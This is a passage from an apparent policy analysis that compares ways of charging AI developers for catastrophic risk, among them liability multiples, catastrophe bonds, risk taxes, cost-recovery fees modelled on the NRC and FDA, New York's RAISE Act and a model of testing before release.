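Overcharging may also help when a product's worst harms are too large for full liability to be practical. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) studies partly autonomous products, such as self-driving vehicles, whose AI can cause ordinary accidents but may also create a risk of such extreme harm. Manufacturers may then give the AI too much autonomy. Chen and Hua find that making manufacturers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can reduce this excess autonomy and increase welfare, even if it also reduces research and development spending. Hua (2024) adds in a seminar abstract that the best level of liability differs for AI and human users even when they cause identical losses.

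Suppose an AI product causes $1bn a year in ordinary accidents and $4bn a year in expected extreme harm that the manufacturer could never pay for, and both rise in proportion to the AI's autonomy. If courts charge the manufacturer five times the harm from ordinary accidents, it pays $5bn a year, the product's full expected cost, and so has the right incentive to limit autonomy.

The manufacturer also has the right incentive to do what Chen and Hua call balanced research, which reduces both risks. Halving both would save society $2.5bn a year and the manufacturer the same amount. But research that halved only the extreme risk would save society $2bn and the manufacturer nothing, because the manufacturer would still cause just as many ordinary accidents. Raising the multiple wouldn't help. In the version published in the *Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot achieve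 full efficiency when research targets extreme risk, and that regulations limiting that risk can perform better.

Their result supports extra liability where the law cannot charge for extreme risk directly, but not a loading on a premium that already includes that risk. In the hypothetical, a state that collected the $4bn in advance and also multiplied accident damages by five would charge for the extreme risk twice. Weil's punitive damages would also reward targeted research in principle, but only if courts noticed that the research had made catastrophe less likely.

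### Catastrophe bonds for AI

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, either voluntarily or as a condition of a licence. A separate legal entity would hold investors' money as collateral, and the developer would pay the investors a coupon. If a specified AI catastrophe occurred, some or all of the collateral would go towards the damages.

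The coupon would consist of a base rate plus a surcharge that was lower for developers with better safety practices. Independent assessors would score those practices in a Catastrophic Risk Index, similar to a credit rating. Developers would have to accept outside audits and publish information about their risks.

The bond would also need a trigger to determine when investors lose their money. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying when an AI system did something measurable, such as gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but someone would have to decide which measurements reliably indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on industry-wide AI losses would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, but it would weaken each company's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining approaches, perhaps by moving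 the money into escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirmed liability.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and add four to six times that amount to compensate investors. The total coupon would be 10–14%, or five to seven times expected loss. Investors would want some of this compensation because an AI catastrophe would probably also cause AI shares to fall. Hurricane bonds mostly avoid this problem, and Swiss Re's *ILS market insights* (2026) reports that catastrophe bonds continued to show a low correlation with wider financial markets. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, says that insurers typically aren't expected to buy catastrophe bonds covering perils they already face in their main business. Investors with large holdings of AI shares have a similar reason to avoid AI catastrophe bonds, although Reti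 and Weil suggest that buyers could offset the risk by betting against technology stocks.

The proposed market would be too small to justify costly precautions by itself. Reti and Weil imagine five developers each paying about $10m a year, enough to support $350m to $500m of collateral. Even a developer that eliminated its coupon through perfect safety practices would save only about $10m a year, while the precautions in the running example cost $30bn. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years, but the savings would still be far too small. The audits might matter more than the price, since they could reveal dangers that regulators or customers would act on.

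Reti and Weil say that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that AI is riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors distrusted the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

### What a loading costs

If the government charged six times expected loss, the middle of Reti and Weil's range, the careful developer in the running example would pay $120bn instead of $20bn. That charge and the $30bn it spends on precautions would use up its $150bn earnings, so it would have no reason to undertake a run worth $100bn to society. Any run with the same costs and risk that earned between $50bn and $150bn would be worth doing for society but unprofitable for the developer.

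Trout argues that AI's potential benefits to people other than its developers justify keeping premiums affordable. If runs have such benefits, even a premium set at expected loss, with no loading, could stop worthwhile ones. For example, a run that cost $50bn in total, earned the developer $40bn and gave others $30bn in benefits would be worth doing, but the developer would abandon it.

The effect of a loading also depends on its form. A proportional loading multiplies the expected loss, while a fixed surcharge adds the same amount whatever the risk.

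| In $bn | Premium without precautions | Premium with precautions | Saving from precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-loss premium | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Six times expected loss | 600 | 120 | 480 |
| Expected loss plus a fixed 100 | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The two loaded premiums cost a careful developer the same, but only the proportional one increases how much the developer saves by taking precautions. The fixed surcharge affects only whether the run happens. With a proportional loading of λ, a developer spending x on care minimises x + (1 + λ)p(x)h, where p(x)h is the expected loss. It keeps spending until another dollar of care reduces expected loss by only 1/(1 + λ) dollars.

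A large proportional loading can therefore make a developer take too much care. Suppose the developer could spend another $50bn to reduce the chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. This would prevent only $10bn of expected loss, but with premiums at six times expected loss, it would save the developer $60bn. The developer would buy the precautions and go ahead with the run, making $10bn. Society's gain would fall from $100bn to $60bn.

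A small proportional loading can be useful when the agency underestimates how much precautions help. If it recognised only a third of their benefit, a 20% loading would raise the discount from about $27bn to $32bn, and the developer would take the precautions.

The government could also return the extra money without weakening the incentive. If it estimated the risk correctly and applied a 20% loading, a careful developer would pay $24bn and a careless one $120bn. A fixed refund of $4bn would reduce those charges to $20bn and $116bn. The careful developer would pay exactly its expected loss, and its precautions would still save it $96bn, compared with $80bn without the loading. The government would have to base the refund on the size of the run, though, or developers could make money by starting small, harmless ones.

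## The case for a risk tax without an indemnity

Since a government could never pay out on an extinction indemnity, it could drop the indemnity and levy the charge openly as a tax. In the running example, the developer would still pay $20bn with precautions and $100bn without them. Unlike with an indemnity, if a disaster happened and the courts still worked, victims could sue the developer for whatever assets it had.

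### Liability as a second check

Under an indemnity, a developer has no other financial incentive to take precautions if its premium undervalues them. If the agency recognised only a third of their benefit, an indemnified developer would skip them, because its premium would fall by less than the $30bn they cost. A taxed developer would take them, because it would save about $26.7bn in tax and another $4bn in expected liability, which is slightly more than they cost.

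The margin is thin because a developer with $500bn can pay only a twentieth of a $10tn loss. Liability is a much better check on smaller disasters. Suppose the agency has overlooked a 5% chance that a fault in the model will cause a $200bn blackout, and that $5bn of extra testing would reduce the chance to 1%. A developer that could be sued would pay for the testing, because it could afford the full $200bn in damages and the testing would reduce its expected loss by $8bn. An indemnified developer would save nothing by testing, even if its own engineers knew about the fault.

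Against extinction, liability adds nothing, so a tax and a premium of the same size deter equally.

### Charging twice for the same harm

If a developer pays a tax equal to the full expected loss and is also liable for damages, it pays twice for the part of the loss that a court could collect. With precautions, the developer pays $20bn in tax and expects to pay $1bn in damages, a total of $21bn for an expected loss of $20bn. The extra $1bn works like a 5% loading and would stop only runs that earn between $50bn and $51bn.

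The overlap is proportionally larger for smaller disasters. If the agency knew about the blackout, it would charge a developer that had done the testing $2bn in tax, and the developer would expect to pay another $2bn in damages.

A credit can correct this. The agency estimates what the developer can expect to pay in court and subtracts that amount from the tax.

| In $bn | Without precautions | With precautions |
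|---|---|---|
| Tax at full expected loss | 100 | 20 |
| Expected liability | 5 | 1 |
| Total without a credit | 105 | 21 |
| Credit | 5 | 1 |
| Tax after the credit | 95 | 19 |
| Total with the credit | 100 | 20 |

Let p be the probability of the disaster, h the harm, y the developer's assets and q the chance that victims could trace the harm to the developer and win. When the harm exceeds the developer's assets, expected liability is pqy, so the tax after the credit should be p(h − qy). If the developer could pay for the harm in full and victims were certain to win, the credit would cancel the tax and the developer would face only liability. For extinction, q is zero, so the developer gets no credit. This is close to Shavell's advice to rely on liability first and tax only the shortfall, although he was thinking of injurers who escape suit rather than those who can't pay.

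The agency has to give the credit before the disaster. If it instead let developers deduct past tax from later damages, one that had paid $20bn would owe victims $9.98tn rather than $10tn. The developer would lose everything either way, so the deduction would be worth nothing.

The credit also removes one reason for hiding assets. If a developer moved the training run into a subsidiary with only $1bn in assets, its expected liability would fall from $1bn to $2m, but so would its credit, and the tax plus expected liability would still total $20bn. However, a developer could show the agency $500bn in assets, collect the larger credit and then pay the money out to shareholders. The agency would have to require the developer to keep the assets, or equivalent insurance, for as long as the model could do harm.

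### What the indemnity offers

The indemnity makes a developer's costs predictable. With it, a careful developer pays $20bn and owes nothing more. Under the tax alone, the same developer pays $19bn after the credit but keeps a 0.2% chance of losing everything it has. A risk-neutral firm would be indifferent between the two, but its lenders might prefer the indemnity.

Predictability also helps when developers underestimate the risk. A developer that thought the blackout a tenth as likely as it really is would skip the $5bn of testing, because it would expect to save only $0.8bn in damages. If the agency knew the true risk, it would offer an $8bn discount on the premium for testing, and the developer would take it. For smaller disasters, then, an indemnity works better than liability when the agency understands the risk better than the developer does, and worse when the developer understands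 it better. A government that trusted neither's estimate could withhold the credit and accept some double charging in exchange for a backup.

The other argument for an indemnity is that it compensates victims. After a survivable $10tn disaster, the developer's $500bn would pay them five cents for each dollar lost, and an indemnity would oblige the state to pay the rest. But even without one, the state could pay claims from public funds and then sue the developer to recover what it could. Compensation is therefore an argument for a victims' fund, which a tax could finance as easily as a premium.

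### Pricing dangerous virus research

Liability is weakest when no court can tell who was responsible. Biologists faced this problem after 2012, when several research groups produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals through the air. Supporters said the work would improve surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared a laboratory accident or deliberate misuse. The US government stopped funding such experiments and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

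*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes adding the monetary value of the expected harm to the cost of each research grant. Funders could then judge whether the science was worth its full cost, as they already do with salaries and equipment. The paper argues that nobody would therefore need to put a number on the benefits.

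They describe two ways of setting the price. In the first, a government could require laboratories to buy liability insurance, after making them liable for accidents even without negligence, which can be hard to prove. After poorly maintained drains caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England in 2007, prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that a specific party had been negligent. As in Weil's proposal for AI, insurers would have their own money at stake, but the law would probably have to cap their cover because a pandemic could bankrupt even the largest reinsurers. The market might also be too small to repay the cost of modelling the risk.

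A state body could instead assess the danger and convert expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, a figure inferred from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Laboratories would pay the resulting charge to a central authority before doing the work.

Farquhar and colleagues see the main advantage of this central route in cases of misuse. If terrorists used a published paper to make a virus, victims would need a long legal dispute to establish whether the laboratory was liable, and they might never learn which paper the terrorists had read. Under the central route, nobody has to trace the harm, because the laboratory pays for the risk when it does the research. Gryphon concluded that the risks from misuse looked at least as large as those from accidents, so a price that covered only accidents could leave out half the risk or more.

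The same reasoning applies to AI models that criminals or terrorists might misuse. If half of the careful developer's $20bn expected loss came from misuse that no court could trace, its expected liability would fall from $1bn to $500m. The credit would also fall by $500m, raising the tax to $19.5bn.

The central route also has weaknesses. Assessors have no money at stake, so laboratories may find it easier to lobby them than to talk an insurer into a lower price. Research might move to countries that don't charge. Laboratories might also conceal accidents if reporting them raised the charge. One remedy Farquhar and colleagues suggest is for assessors to ignore recent accidents, which would protect reporting but discard some of the best evidence about which laboratories are careless. To save administrative costs, Farquhar and colleagues would also allow a single price for a whole category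 of similar work, but then a laboratory could not lower its own charge by taking precautions.

Farquhar and colleagues don't intend the charge to shrink the life sciences. Laboratories have an implied guarantee because the public bears most of the cost of a serious accident, and a charge would remove that subsidy. They suggest increasing research budgets to compensate, so that scientists move to safer projects instead of doing less research. They don't specify whether a laboratory that had paid could still be sued, so a government could run their scheme as either a premium or a risk tax.

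### The US vaccine excise

The United States has taxed vaccines since 1988 to compensate people they may have injured. The tax is a rare example of a government varying a charge according to the harm a product might do, although the government later stopped varying it. It isn't a pure risk tax, because Congress also protected manufacturers from most lawsuits and required injured people to claim from the compensation programme before they could sue.

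The original tax on the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) was $4.56 a dose, 76 times the six-cent tax on the version without the pertussis component (US Code, 2012). In August 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents, which manufacturers pay for each component of a combined vaccine. A price list from the CDC (2003), the US public health agency, shows $2.25 of tax in each dose of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, or 75 cents for each of its three components. The other flat-rate figures in the table use the same calculation.

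| Vaccine | Tax per dose before August 1997 | Tax per dose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis | $4.56 | $2.25 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $4.44 | $2.25 |
| Polio | $0.29 | $0.75 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | $0.06 | $1.50 |

Cost seems to have been a major reason for the change. In 1995 the Clinton administration proposed a flat rate of 51 cents per component to replace what the trade press called a risk-based scale. According to Pink Sheet's *Vaccine excise tax flat rate proposed by HHS would reduce industry payments*, this would have halved the industry's payments. It would also have saved the government $46.8m in a year, because the government was paying the tax on vaccines it bought for children. Another trade article, *Vaccine Prices Should Drop* (1997), links the proposed cut to the programme's progress through its backlog of older injury claims. That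 can't be the whole explanation, because Pink Sheet had reported in 1993 that the tax financed only claims about vaccines given since the programme began in 1988.

The risks had not become equal. HRSA runs the programme, and its *Data & Statistics* (2026) shows about three successful claims for every million doses of flu vaccine between 2006 and 2024, but only about one for every ten million doses of the vaccine against Hib, a cause of childhood meningitis. The tax on both is 75 cents. These figures are a rough guide to risk, because most awards come from settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Still, a 29-fold difference in successful claims per dose is hard to reconcile with a single tax rate.

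The tax also doesn't match what the programme pays out. The US Treasury's *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024) report shows about $4.6bn invested at the end of September 2024. HRSA paid out $206.6m in fiscal 2025, including lawyers' fees, so the fund could cover about 22 years of claims at that rate with no further income. The programme had paid about $5.7bn in total by August 2026.

Even the original rates gave manufacturers little reward for care. They depended on the diseases a vaccine covered, and the $4.56 rate applied to any combination containing pertussis, so a manufacturer that developed a safer pertussis vaccine would have paid the same tax as its rivals. The excise shows that a government can charge different rates for different levels of risk, at least when it has a record of injuries to work from. It also shows how easily buyers and sellers can agree to flatten those rates, and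 an AI agency would have no comparable record to use in defending its rates.

### Taxes proposed for AI

By the middle of 2026, American politicians had proposed several taxes on AI, but none would rise with the chance of a catastrophe. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wanted technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers and infrastructure, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax with attention to data centres' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers had approved a tax on data centres' electricity.

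Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI developers impose on others, but they call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". To address the dangers of very large models, they suggest taxing excess profits, meaning profits above some ordinary level. This avoids having to estimate the risk or define a large model by its size or training compute, a threshold they expect developers would restructure to avoid. However, they acknowledge that the tax doesn't put a price on any particular harm.

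In the running example, suppose the government took 20% of the profit from the run. The careless developer would pay $30bn and the careful one $24bn, because precautions are deductible. Those sums are not far from the careful run's $20bn expected loss. But spending $30bn on precautions would save the developer only $6bn in tax and $4bn in expected liability, so it would skip them. The tax would not stop a dangerous run either, because a developer that earned $40bn from a run with an expected loss of $100bn would keep $32bn after tax.

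Faivre and Cen propose a lower tax for models that do well on safety benchmarks, which comes closer to rewarding care. They warn that firms might learn to pass the tests without doing much to reduce the underlying risk. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes combining corrective taxes and penalties with tax credits for safety research. A research credit makes safety work cheaper, but it rewards the spending whether or not the risk falls.

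Faivre and Cen also worry that firms may treat a tax as permission to do harm, which is especially troubling when the harm is irreversible. Any Pigouvian tax does give permission in that sense, and an indemnity goes further by protecting the payer from lawsuits.

Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes a tax that would give developers much of that protection in another way. He would impose an income tax on each AI system that learns from experience and that its programmers can't fully control. The tax would depend on the system's scores on indices of harm, such as how often it makes things up or how much copyrighted material it was trained on. To separate the system from its owner's other business, the law would make the owner fully liable for the system's harms unless the owner put the system in a separate company. Avi-Yonah is sure that every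 AI corporation would do so, as companies did with asbestos.

For the harms Avi-Yonah discusses, mainly defamation and copyright infringement, the separate company might have enough money to pay. For a catastrophe it would be nearly judgment-proof, so the tax would have to provide almost all the deterrence, as a premium does under an indemnity, but victims would not receive the compensation an indemnity provides. An income tax would also collect nothing from a dangerous system that made no profit. Avi-Yonah says that the ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue because it eliminates the behaviour it targets, whereas a Pigouvian tax should still collect $20bn from the careful developer, because its run is worth doing.

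A tax may be easier to enact than an indemnity. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax legislation through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Rules about who can sue a developer are not tax provisions, so they might need the larger majority required to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen also want AI taxes to give regulators a steady income for audits, monitoring and enforcement. They note that the tax rate doesn't need to match the harm closely for this purpose, as long as it raises enough to pay for the oversight.

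## The case for fees that recover only the cost of oversight

A cost-recovery fee lets a government charge for AI oversight without estimating how much harm AI might do, which would require agreeing on the chance of a disaster and putting a price on lost lives. If an agency expected to spend $200m next year supervising ten AI developers, it could charge each of them $20m.

Supporters of such a fee would rely on inspectors and licence conditions for safety, and use the fee to fund that oversight. The legislature has already approved the budget, so the agency knows how much it has to collect. Companies could still challenge the fee in court, but over staff hours and overheads, not over how likely AI is to kill people. The agency could also start hiring now. Faivre and Cen point out that much of the government's capacity to oversee AI lacks funding, and that governments struggle to compete with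 private companies for people who understand the technology.

Licence conditions can also work despite some errors that would make a premium fail. In the running example, the regulator only needs to know that the $30bn precautions would prevent more than $30bn of expected harm. If it thought a disaster was ten times as likely as it is, it would still require the same precautions, and the developer would go ahead with a run worth $100bn to society. An agency that made the same mistake in setting a premium would charge the careful developer $200bn, and the developer would abandon the run. This advantage disappears if the regulator also decides which runs are worth the risk, because the same mistake might then lead it to forbid this one.

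Underestimating the risk hurts both approaches. A regulator that thought a disaster was a tenth as likely as it is would see no reason to require the precautions, and a premium based on that estimate would be too low to induce them.

### How the nuclear regulator calculates its fees

American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some excluded activities. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out two main charges. Service fees, mostly charged by the hour, pay for work on a particular company's applications and inspections, and annual fees pay for the rest.

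To set the hourly rate, the NRC divides $788.9m in salaries, support and overheads by the 2.34m hours it expects staff to spend directly on regulatory work. The result is $337, up from $318 the year before. The rate rose mainly because the agency expected to have about 121 fewer staff doing that work, which left fewer hours over which to spread the overheads. Applicants with advanced reactor designs pay $154 an hour, because Congress excluded most overheads from their rate.

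The annual fee for a power reactor comes from a similar calculation.

| Step | $m |
|---|---|
| Budget for regulating operating reactors | 682.4 |
| Less expected service fees | 158.6 |
| Plus shares of waste and transport costs, after a billing adjustment | 3.8 |
| Total to collect in annual fees | 527.6 |
| Fee for each of 95 reactors | 5.554 |

Each reactor pays the same basic fee of $5.554m, whether it stands near a city or in open country, or $5.879m if it is in the combined category that includes spent fuel storage. The basic fee rose from $5.319m partly because of construction costs for an office relocation. If the Palisades plant in Michigan had not returned to service as the 95th payer, splitting the same total among 94 reactors would have cost each about $59,000 more. Reopening Palisades therefore lowered the fee for the other reactors, even though it added one that could have an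 accident.

The NRC also collects fees for the federal nuclear indemnity and for information requests, but together they are too small to show up in a table given in millions of dollars.

### What drug companies pay

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The agency sets a revenue target by adjusting a base figure for inflation and other factors. For fiscal 2027 the base is about $1.5bn, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Application fees raise a fifth of the target, and annual fees on approved drugs raise the rest. To set the application fee, the FDA divides that fifth by the number of fee-paying applications it expects, which it bases on a ten-year average.

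The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page gives the rates for fiscal 2027:

| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| Application that requires clinical data | $4,600,753 |
| Application that does not | $2,300,376 |
| Annual fee for each approved product, up to five per application | $416,857 |

A drug application with clinical data takes more work to review, so it costs twice as much as one without. The fee doesn't depend on how dangerous the drug is, so a company would pay the same to submit a new opioid as a new eye drop if both needed clinical data. The application fee for 2027 fell by 1.7% from the previous year, even though base revenue rose by almost 6%. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggests that staff cuts or a recovery in the number of applications might explain the lower fees.

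Other rules tie the fee to the agency's work. If the FDA refuses to accept an application for review, it refunds 75% of the fee. Companies that use a voucher for priority review pay an extra fee, based on how much more the average priority review costs the agency than a standard one (FDA, 2025). A small business can apply for a waiver on its first application. This helps new companies enter the market, but it means that some of the firms least able to pay damages contribute nothing.

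Fees can make a regulator dependent on the industry it supervises. The FDA says its fees have been important in speeding up drug reviews. Congress has to renew them every five years, and the current programme expires in September 2027. The agency therefore has a reason to work at a pace that satisfies the companies paying for its reviews. The NRC is also under pressure to work faster and, following an executive order, is introducing caps on some of its service fees, which it expects to make reviews more efficient. A similar cap at an AI agency could discourage inspectors from spending extra time on an unfamiliar model.

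### One reactor's fee and its accident risk

To compare the NRC's annual fee with an expected-loss premium, suppose a severe accident would cost $200bn, roughly in line with Japanese government estimates for Fukushima. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 years combined and had two accidents of that severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That suggests a chance of about one in 10,000 per reactor per year, though American reactors may be safer than the world average.

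| Annual chance of a $200bn accident | Expected cost per year | NRC annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $20m | $5.554m |
| 1 in 36,000 | $5.6m | $5.554m |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2m | $5.554m |

The two charges are broadly similar in size, but only by coincidence. An operator that reduced its chance of an accident from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 would save $18m a year under an expected-loss premium, but its annual NRC fee would stay the same.

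The comparison also gives some support to cost recovery. A large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year, so a charge of a few million for its remaining risk would rarely affect whether it ran. If licence conditions have already made accidents that unlikely, the government loses little by not pricing the remaining risk. The running example is different because the AI developer's run, even with precautions, has an expected loss of $20bn, about 20 times the NRC's annual budget.

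### Whether a licence can replace the price

A cost-recovery fee gives developers no reason to take extra care, but supporters reply that it doesn't need to, because a careless developer would lose its licence.

This threat can be stronger than a premium. With the precautions, the developer would keep about $119bn of its $150bn earnings after subtracting their cost and $1bn in expected liability. Without a licence, it would earn nothing. Under an expected-loss premium, skipping the precautions would cost it only $50bn.

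But the threat works only if inspectors are likely to catch a careless developer. A developer that skipped the precautions and escaped notice would keep about $145bn after expected liability. If inspectors stopped careless runs before the developer earned anything from them, they would need to catch about 18% of those runs to make compliance the better choice. The fee therefore affects safety through the number of capable inspectors it pays for. A premium that rewards precautions would also need inspectors.

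A licence works less well when the best precaution is one the regulator hasn't thought of. A developer that has met every condition gains little by looking for further ways to reduce the risk. An hourly fee offers a slight reward, since a well-run company might need less inspection. But the precautions reduce an expected-loss premium by $80bn. To save that much at the NRC's hourly rate, a developer would have to avoid 237 million hours of inspection, about 100 times as many as NRC staff spend directly on regulation in a year.

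Like other safety rules, a licence also leaves the remaining risk unpriced, so some runs go ahead that shouldn't. A run that earned $40bn would leave the developer about $9bn after the cost of precautions, the fee and its expected liability, but society would lose $10bn. The same problem affects any run that earns between about $31bn and $50bn. The regulator could refuse to license such runs, but it would first have to estimate their expected harm and compare it with their benefits, and cost recovery was supposed to avoid the need for that estimate.

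### When a fee becomes a tax

The NRC charges service fees under the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, which lets federal agencies recover the cost of services they provide to identifiable recipients. It charges annual fees under a later law that specifically requires it to recover the rest of its budget. The Supreme Court's rulings explain why an agency might need both laws.

In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), cable companies challenged a fee of 30 cents per subscriber that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed under the 1952 statute to recover the cost of regulating them. The Court held that the agency could charge the companies for benefits they received, but not for the cost of protecting the public, because that would be a tax, and taxation is Congress's job.

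Congress can hand over more of that job if it does so clearly. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), a pipeline company objected to fees that paid for the federal pipeline safety programme. The Court unanimously upheld them and said it didn't matter whether they were fees or taxes. Congress had specified who would pay and how the government could use the money, and had capped the total at 105% of the programme's funding. The Court read the 1974 decision as requiring only that Congress clearly state its intention to let an agency recover such costs.

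The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the taxing power in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under an emergency law that allowed him to "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs, because a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. They described raising revenue as the defining feature of a tax. They also noted that the government had conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission can't tax share trading, even though Congress has authorised it to regulate that trading. Three of the six added that Congress must speak clearly to delegate a power of such economic importance. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the law was enough to decide the case.

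A risk-priced premium would probably count as a tax under these decisions because it would raise far more than the agency spends and would charge developers for danger to the public. The agency could describe part of the premium as payment for the indemnity, which benefits the developer, but the indemnity's expected value to the careful developer is only $1bn. The other $19bn of that developer's $20bn premium would be hard to defend as a fee under the 1952 statute. A risk tax would be even harder to defend as a fee because it includes no indemnity.

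Congress could still create the charge despite the label, but an AI agency with only a general power to regulate could not create a premium on its own. Congress would have to authorise the premium expressly, and the Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to begin in the House of Representatives. The law would also need to guide the agency, for example by telling it to charge expected loss and explaining how to calculate it. The law might not need to set a fixed maximum, since in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court upheld charges on telephone companies even though Congress had set no numerical cap. But the three justices who demanded clear authorisation in the tariff case noted that Congress usually limits the size and duration of tariffs when it lets the President set them. A cap would make an AI premium safer in court, although it could hold the premium below expected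 loss.

### What frontier AI laws charge

New York has chosen a cost-recovery fee. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500m in revenue the previous year. To develop, deploy or operate such models in New York, these companies must first file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the cost of administering the law. According to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul approved a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in March 2026, and the fees will support it.

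The Act says companies will pay "in pro rata shares" but doesn't say what the shares will be proportional to. If the office cost $10m a year and covered five developers, equal shares would be $2m each. The office could instead charge more to companies with higher revenue or larger models. Dividing the bill in proportion to training compute would make it look a little more like a charge for risk, but the total would still depend on the office's expenses.

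MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier versions of the bill contained no such assessment, and California's frontier AI law has none either. The original New York bill required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Developers now only have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not charge developers of general-purpose models a levy to fund their supervision. It does require some high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices, to pass an assessment by an independent body, which the provider pays.

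New York charges a fee but does not require the licence that is supposed to make cost recovery work. The disclosure statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and developers do not need the state's approval to release a model. They write and publish their own safety frameworks, which they then have to follow. If a large developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for each later one. Those penalties would not persuade the developer in the running example to spend $30bn on precautions. The developer could also leave the precautions out of its framework, so that skipping them would not break it.

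## The case for permission instead of price

Under a permission regime, a developer could not release a model until a regulator approved it, and the regulator could require tests first. The regulator would still have to judge how dangerous the model was, but it would use that judgement to approve or refuse the release instead of to set a charge.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude that Pigouvian taxes fail when developers and regulators disagree about risk, and that mandatory testing followed by an approval decision succeeds. Their argument is convincing against taxes on harm that has already happened, but much weaker against a premium that the government sets in advance.

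### A model of testing and release

The model has one developer, which has already designed an algorithm, and N people who might use it. In the first of two periods, the developer chooses how many people can use the algorithm. It can release it to everyone or try it on a small group, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing. In the second period, the developer either releases the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it, based on what it learned in the first.

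Each user gains a benefit b, net of any harm he expects the algorithm to do to him. The developer is a monopolist, so it sets its price at b and collects the whole benefit. Each user also imposes some harm on everyone in the population, for instance by making fraud more common.

Society expects each user to do harm s to each person, while the developer has a lower estimate, d. Neither changes its mind on learning what the other thinks, and the regulator can't observe d. A regulator that shared society's view would release the algorithm to everyone straight away if

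b ≥ (N + χ)s

where χ is 1 if the harm also affects the developer and 0 if it doesn't. Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases if b ≥ χd. When χ is zero, it releases anything people will pay for.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's estimate. If that estimate is wrong, both a tax and an approval rule based on it will be wrong too.

### Why the timing of the tax matters

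Suppose 100 people could use an algorithm and each would gain 50 units of benefit from it. Society expects each user to cause 1 unit of harm to each person, or 100 in total, so it would prefer that the developer not release the algorithm. The developer expects each user to cause only 0.1 units of harm per person, or 10 in total, and would suffer none of it.

| Rule | Tax the developer expects per user | What it expects to keep | Does it release? |
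|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| Tax on realised harm | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Tax on expected harm | 100 | −50 | No |

A tax on realised harm makes the developer pay for whatever damage occurs, much as liability does. If the developer agreed with society about the risk, the tax would lead it to make the right decisions about testing and release. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it releases whenever b ≥ (N + χ)d. It values each user (N + χ)(s − d) more than society does. In the example, this difference is 90, because the developer expects to gain 40 and society expects to lose 50. A developer that was certain its algorithm was harmless would ignore the tax, however high the rate.

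A tax on expected harm uses the regulator's estimate instead. The developer owes 100 per user whatever it believes, so it doesn't release. If the harm also affected the developer, the tax would need a small correction, because the developer would underestimate its own losses as well as everyone else's. The correct tax per user is then

Ns + χ(s − d)

In the example, that would be 100.9 instead of 100.

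The tax might also have to cover harm to users. Guerreiro and colleagues extend the model to users who overlook the harm an algorithm does them, such as weakened memory, and therefore pay too much for it. Suppose an algorithm gives each user 70 of benefit, does him 20 of harm that he doesn't notice, and does 60 of harm to other people. Society loses 10 per user. A developer that charged 70 and paid tax only on the harm to others would make 10 per user, so it would release the algorithm.

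### How much to test

Disagreement causes more trouble when the developer decides how many people to include in a test. Each tester does some harm, but the test may show that a full release would be safe. In the model, a test of m people gives an answer with probability (m/k)^α, where k is the size of the smallest test certain to give one. Because α is below 1, each additional tester raises that probability by less than the one before.

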